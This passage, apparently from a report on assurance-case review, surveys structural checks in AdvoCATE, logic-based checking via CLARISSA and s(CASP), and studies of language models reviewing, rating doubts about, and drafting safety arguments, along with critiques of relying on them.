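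The closest evidence comes from the SAFA experiment described earlier, in which people noticed more changes when the tool coloured them. The participants could still see the unchanged parts, so the results may not carry over to a tool that hides them.

Regulatory approval doesn't help much in judging the methods either. According to Denney and Pai's slides, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepted a safety case for a ground-based radar system that kept unmanned research aircraft away from other traffic off Alaska. But that safety case was mainly a written report, and the agency did not require an explicit argument, so its approval is no evidence that collapsible diagrams or queries help an assessor.

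## Can software take over part of the review?

Software can already check a case for structural faults, such as claims with no support. It can also check some of the logic if someone first translates the claims into a formal language. Neither check shows whether a test report supports the claim above it. Researchers have begun trying language models on questions of meaning, but mostly with cases of fewer than 80 nodes. No published study appears to show that human reviewers find more faults with a model's help.

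Before language models, few tools did much of the review. Only about a fifth of the tools that Maksimov and colleagues graded had strong features for assessing a case. In 2025, Yu and colleagues found only a few earlier methods of automated review. They name AdvoCATE's metrics and ATTEST, which matches patterns in a case's text, and say such methods accept only a restricted form of case.

### Faults in the structure

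AdvoCATE checks a diagram for basic faults, such as loops, duplicate identifiers and more than one top node, each time the author saves it. It lists the faults, and clicking on one takes the author to the node responsible, which helps when the diagram is too big for the screen.

Users can also write their own tests in an extension of AdvoCATE's query language. Denney and Pai use it to test whether every claim leads to evidence. Their formula requires each claim to have a node somewhere below it from which every route down ends in evidence. An evidence node meets that condition by itself, so the test amounts to this:

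For every goal *g*, there is an evidence node *e* such that *g* ⇝ *e*.

They ran it on the 123-node argument about the Swift aircraft pitching nose-down. The argument failed, and AdvoCATE listed the claims at fault. The list must include G3, G4, G7 and G8, the claims in the regulation view described earlier, because none of them has any evidence below it. To find the faulty claims by eye, a reviewer would have to trace 41 claims through a diagram with only five items of evidence.

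The argument's top claim passes this test because there is some evidence below it. A stricter test would require every path of support from a claim to end in evidence, and the top claim would then fail too. Suppose one of the 243 bottom-level claims in the 728-node example lost its evidence. Denney and Pai's test would list only that claim, while the stricter test would list six claims, one at each level. The shorter list makes the gap easier to find, while the longer one shows which conclusions a reviewer should not accept yet.

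When Denney and Pai described these tests, users could not click on a failed claim to find it in the diagram, as they could with the built-in checks. AdvoCATE can also calculate statistics about a case, but these need careful reading. For example, *developedClaimRatio* is the number of undeveloped claims divided by the number of all claims, so a low value is good despite the name. Its value for the battery diagram would be one third.

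### Translating claims into logic

The CLARISSA project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, connected ASCE to an automated reasoning program called s(CASP). *CLARISSA*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how it works. People write their assurance cases in Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE that allows only five kinds of argument step. One kind divides a claim about a system into claims about its parts, and another calculates one value from others.

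Authors also label the object and the property in each claim and, where necessary, the environment, which is the set of conditions in which the claim holds. In the claim that software is correct with respect to its requirements, the object is the software and the property is correctness with respect to the requirements.

ASCE then exports the case as a logic program, in which arguments become rules and items of evidence become facts. A simplified version of the battery argument might contain:

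- *Rule:* the battery system tolerates failures if short circuits are eliminated, thermal runaway is mitigated and the redundancy argument holds.
- *Rule:* short circuits are eliminated if there is a short circuit analysis.
- *Fact:* there is a short circuit analysis.

To test the top claim, s(CASP) works backwards through the rules. It would find support for the claim about short circuits but none for the one about thermal runaway, so the proof would fail. A structural check could find that gap as well, but the labels make further checks possible:

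- *Contradictions.* Different parts of the case define an object, property or environment in conflicting ways.
- *Misused templates.* An author has filled in a reusable piece of argument with the wrong kind of thing, such as a tool's name where the template needs a piece of code.
- *Inadequate evidence.* The case breaks a rule for its field, for example that test cases must come with a report on how much of the software they cover.
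- *Unused definitions.* The authors defined a combination of object, property and environment but never used it in a claim or an item of evidence.

s(CASP) can also report defeaters that nobody has resolved. The environment label might help with mismatches between modules, such as a claim that has to hold seven days a week but has support only for Monday to Friday. The authors would have to record the days in the label.

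Consistent wording matters even more here than in an ordinary case. In the CERN example, "signal", "communicate" and "provide" meant the same thing, but they could become three separate properties that the program would treat as unrelated.

The program also takes as given that a short circuit analysis exists, without checking its quality. Varadarajan and colleagues leave it to human evaluators to decide whether the evidence is strong enough and each step is justified, but they also list ensuring sound reasoning among ASCE's functions. Most likely, ASCE enforces the form of the argument and people judge its content.

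CLARISSA can also carry numerical doubts up through the argument. Its preferred rule estimates the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about its sub-claims and about the reasoning that connects them. This is deliberately cautious, but in a large case it requires very low doubt about each bottom-level claim. If evaluators had a doubt of 0.1% about each of the 243 bottom-level claims in the 728-node example, and none about the reasoning, the doubt about the top claim would be 24.3%. To bring that down to 5%, they would need to reduce each bottom-level doubt to about 0.02%.

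The group tried CLARISSA on a safety and security case for part of ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot. Most of the defeaters they recorded were about inadequate justifications or missing evidence. They call the case large but do not say how many nodes it has, how many faults s(CASP) found or how much time it saved. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports positive feedback from authors and evaluators on avionics and nuclear examples, but lists better analysis of large cases as future work.

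### Judging what the argument means

Three recent studies deal with the text's meaning as well as its structure. Yu and colleagues had language models write reviews. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained software to predict links between nodes and to recognise cases written by a language model. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, trained software to rate doubts raised by a language model.

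| Study | Size of the cases |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 24 to 76 nodes |
| Ikhwantri and Marijan | Averages of about 12 to 28 nodes in the different datasets |
| Rohlinger and colleagues | 317 and 506 nodes, but the doubts concerned only nine fragments |

#### Reviews by four language models

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on four published GSN cases, which they first converted into structured text. The models had to apply the four steps that the GSN standard sets for human reviewers, from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it. The team tried three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

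DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. A simpler prompt worsened its average to 2.92. The 1.95 combines scores of 1.24 for informativeness, 1.93 for coherence and 2.68 for usefulness, so its reviews were full of detail and mostly coherent, but only moderately useful.

The models made some mistakes that ordinary software would avoid. In an infusion pump case, two different claims, one about delivering too much fluid and one about delivering too little, had the label G3. Only the second had support, but a review by Gemini described both as unsupported. All four models also missed some duplicate labels and some undeveloped claims. AdvoCATE checks for duplicate identifiers without relying on a model's judgement, so it makes sense to run such checks first and use a language model only for what they cannot cover.

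The models also graded the cases. Their average grades were mostly close to 3 out of 5, but the models agreed on individual grades little better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A company that relied on such a grade could get a different grade by switching models.

The models never received the documents behind the evidence nodes, and they sometimes wrongly reported those documents as a problem. The study therefore tested whether a model can criticise an argument, but not whether it can judge the evidence. The study also had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so the share of real faults the models found is unknown. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and far more capable ones have come out since. The error rates are probably out of date, but whether a model's review helps a human reviewer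 is still unknown.

#### Predicting links

Ikhwantri and Marijan treated a case as a *text-attributed graph*, a network in which every node contains text. They used graph neural networks, which combine a node's text with information from its neighbours. Their data were 46 cases written by people, 39 of them about drones, and 217 generated by GPT-4o.

The software estimated whether two given nodes should be linked. Its score is the probability that it ranks a real link above an unlinked pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The best network, UniGraph, scored 0.855 on human-written cases in the detailed results, although the abstract gives about 0.760. Three small language models given only the text scored between 0.51 and 0.59.

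A tool like this might suggest missing cross-references, such as the six found manually in the CERN study. But the test used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, while a large case has far more unlinked pairs. The 728-node example has 727 links and 528,529 unlinked pairs, counting each direction separately. If the software wrongly suggested links for 1% of the unlinked pairs, a reviewer would have 5,285 false suggestions to check.

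In the test of authorship, the best networks correctly classified about 97% of 72 cases, but always guessing "GPT-4o" would have been right for 85%, because GPT-4o had generated 61 of them. Most of the human-written cases also used a different format, and GPT-4o had added the links to the generated cases in a separate step. The networks may have learned to recognise those differences. Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using the networks to pick out generated arguments for closer inspection, and say that this does not directly assess the quality of a case.

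#### Rating doubts about two larger cases

Rohlinger and colleagues worked with a 317-node case about a car's adaptive cruise control and the 506-node CERN case. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had generated 172 doubts about parts of these two cases. Two reviewers had scored each doubt on how well it explained what was wrong, where and why.

The reviewers often disagreed. For the CERN doubts, Cohen's kappa was between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the question. This makes an automated reviewer harder to test, because even people who know the subject may not agree on what a good criticism looks like.

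Rohlinger and colleagues trained their software mainly on doubts that the two people had scored alike, and tested it on doubts they had scored differently. They report that it improved agreement by about 40%, but the two people were bound to agree poorly on the test set because the researchers had selected it for disagreement. On what was wrong in the CERN case and why, the software agreed with either person about as much as chance would produce (kappa between −0.06 and 0.07).

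The software also scored more leniently than either reviewer. It gave 47 of the 50 CERN doubts in the test set the top score for explaining what was wrong, while one reviewer gave that score to 23 and the other to 42. As a filter, it would approve nearly everything and save a reviewer very little work.

### The case against relying on language models

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific evidence to support the growing interest in these uses. They found 14 works, eight of which tested whether the models were effective. Some of the tests were quizzes about notation, and a model could have learned the answers from online manuals.

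Six studies compared a model's output with arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman object that the models may have seen the examples in training and that small academic examples leave out much of what real safety work requires. They conclude that there was no evidence that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments in any field.

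The newer studies answer only part of this. Yu and colleagues included a recent case to reduce the risk that the models had already seen it, but their cases were still small and public. Rohlinger and colleagues used larger cases but tested the rating of doubts, not a complete review.

Graydon and Lehman also worry about mistakes in fluent text. In their example, a Google search for safety cases for "PES" (presumably programmable electronic systems) returned an AI-generated summary that explained claims and evidence reasonably well but applied them to masks, gloves and body suits. The summary apparently treated PES as PPE, personal protective equipment. Any engineer would notice that, but a mistake about a valve's failure rate, written just as fluently, could be much harder to spot.

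They expect language models to struggle with unusual cases because the models reproduce patterns from their training data. That prediction needs retesting with current models. Their more lasting concern is that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a case, and nobody knows how well people do it. A reviewer given a polished list of 20 problems might check those 20 and never read the rest of the argument. Better models could make this worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake in the model's work has less reason to keep looking.

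Graydon and Lehman also doubt that automating some of the typing would save much, because they think the hard part of an assurance case is the thinking. They suggest comparing language models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers. None of the three newer studies made that comparison.

#### Replies to the critics

Parasoft, a software company, responds that language models can usefully draft safety documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. That restriction should reduce invented references. But a real test report can fail to support the claim that cites it, so somebody has to read the report.

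*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) compares the models with people, who also find this work difficult. Bloomfield, who worked on CLARISSA, thinks engineers must currently justify using AI but may later have to justify not using it. That would be reasonable if controlled tests showed that reviewers missed fewer faults when working with AI.

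Bloomfield also distinguishes people who produce good cases despite struggling from those who produce them because they struggle. One practitioner Cheng and colleagues interviewed, P4, valued writing a safety case because it exposed hidden assumptions. If much of the benefit comes from writing the case, a tool that does the writing could remove that benefit.

Yu and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that people may rely on the models too much and that filtering and correcting the reviews could raise costs. They recommend using the models to assist human reviewers.

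### When software writes the argument

*SmartGSN* uses language models to draft arguments. The user supplies an argument pattern and information about the system, GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo fills in the pattern, and the user corrects the result. The developers want to speed up first drafts so that authors can spend their time improving them, but they tested the tool on cases with fewer than 30 nodes.

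The corrections could take a while. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared the links in cases generated by GPT-4o with those in human-written versions, using a score on which 1 means a perfect match. One set of cases scored 0.18 and the other 0.50. This did not test SmartGSN directly, because GPT-4o added the links afterwards. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the links are wrong, since there can be more than one good way to structure an argument. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer should check the links between the boxes in a generated case as carefully as the boxes themselves.

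Automatic generation can also produce much bigger cases, even without a language model. NASA used AdvoCATE to generate an airliner argument of over 2,000 nodes, which would take about 167 hours to review at five minutes a node.
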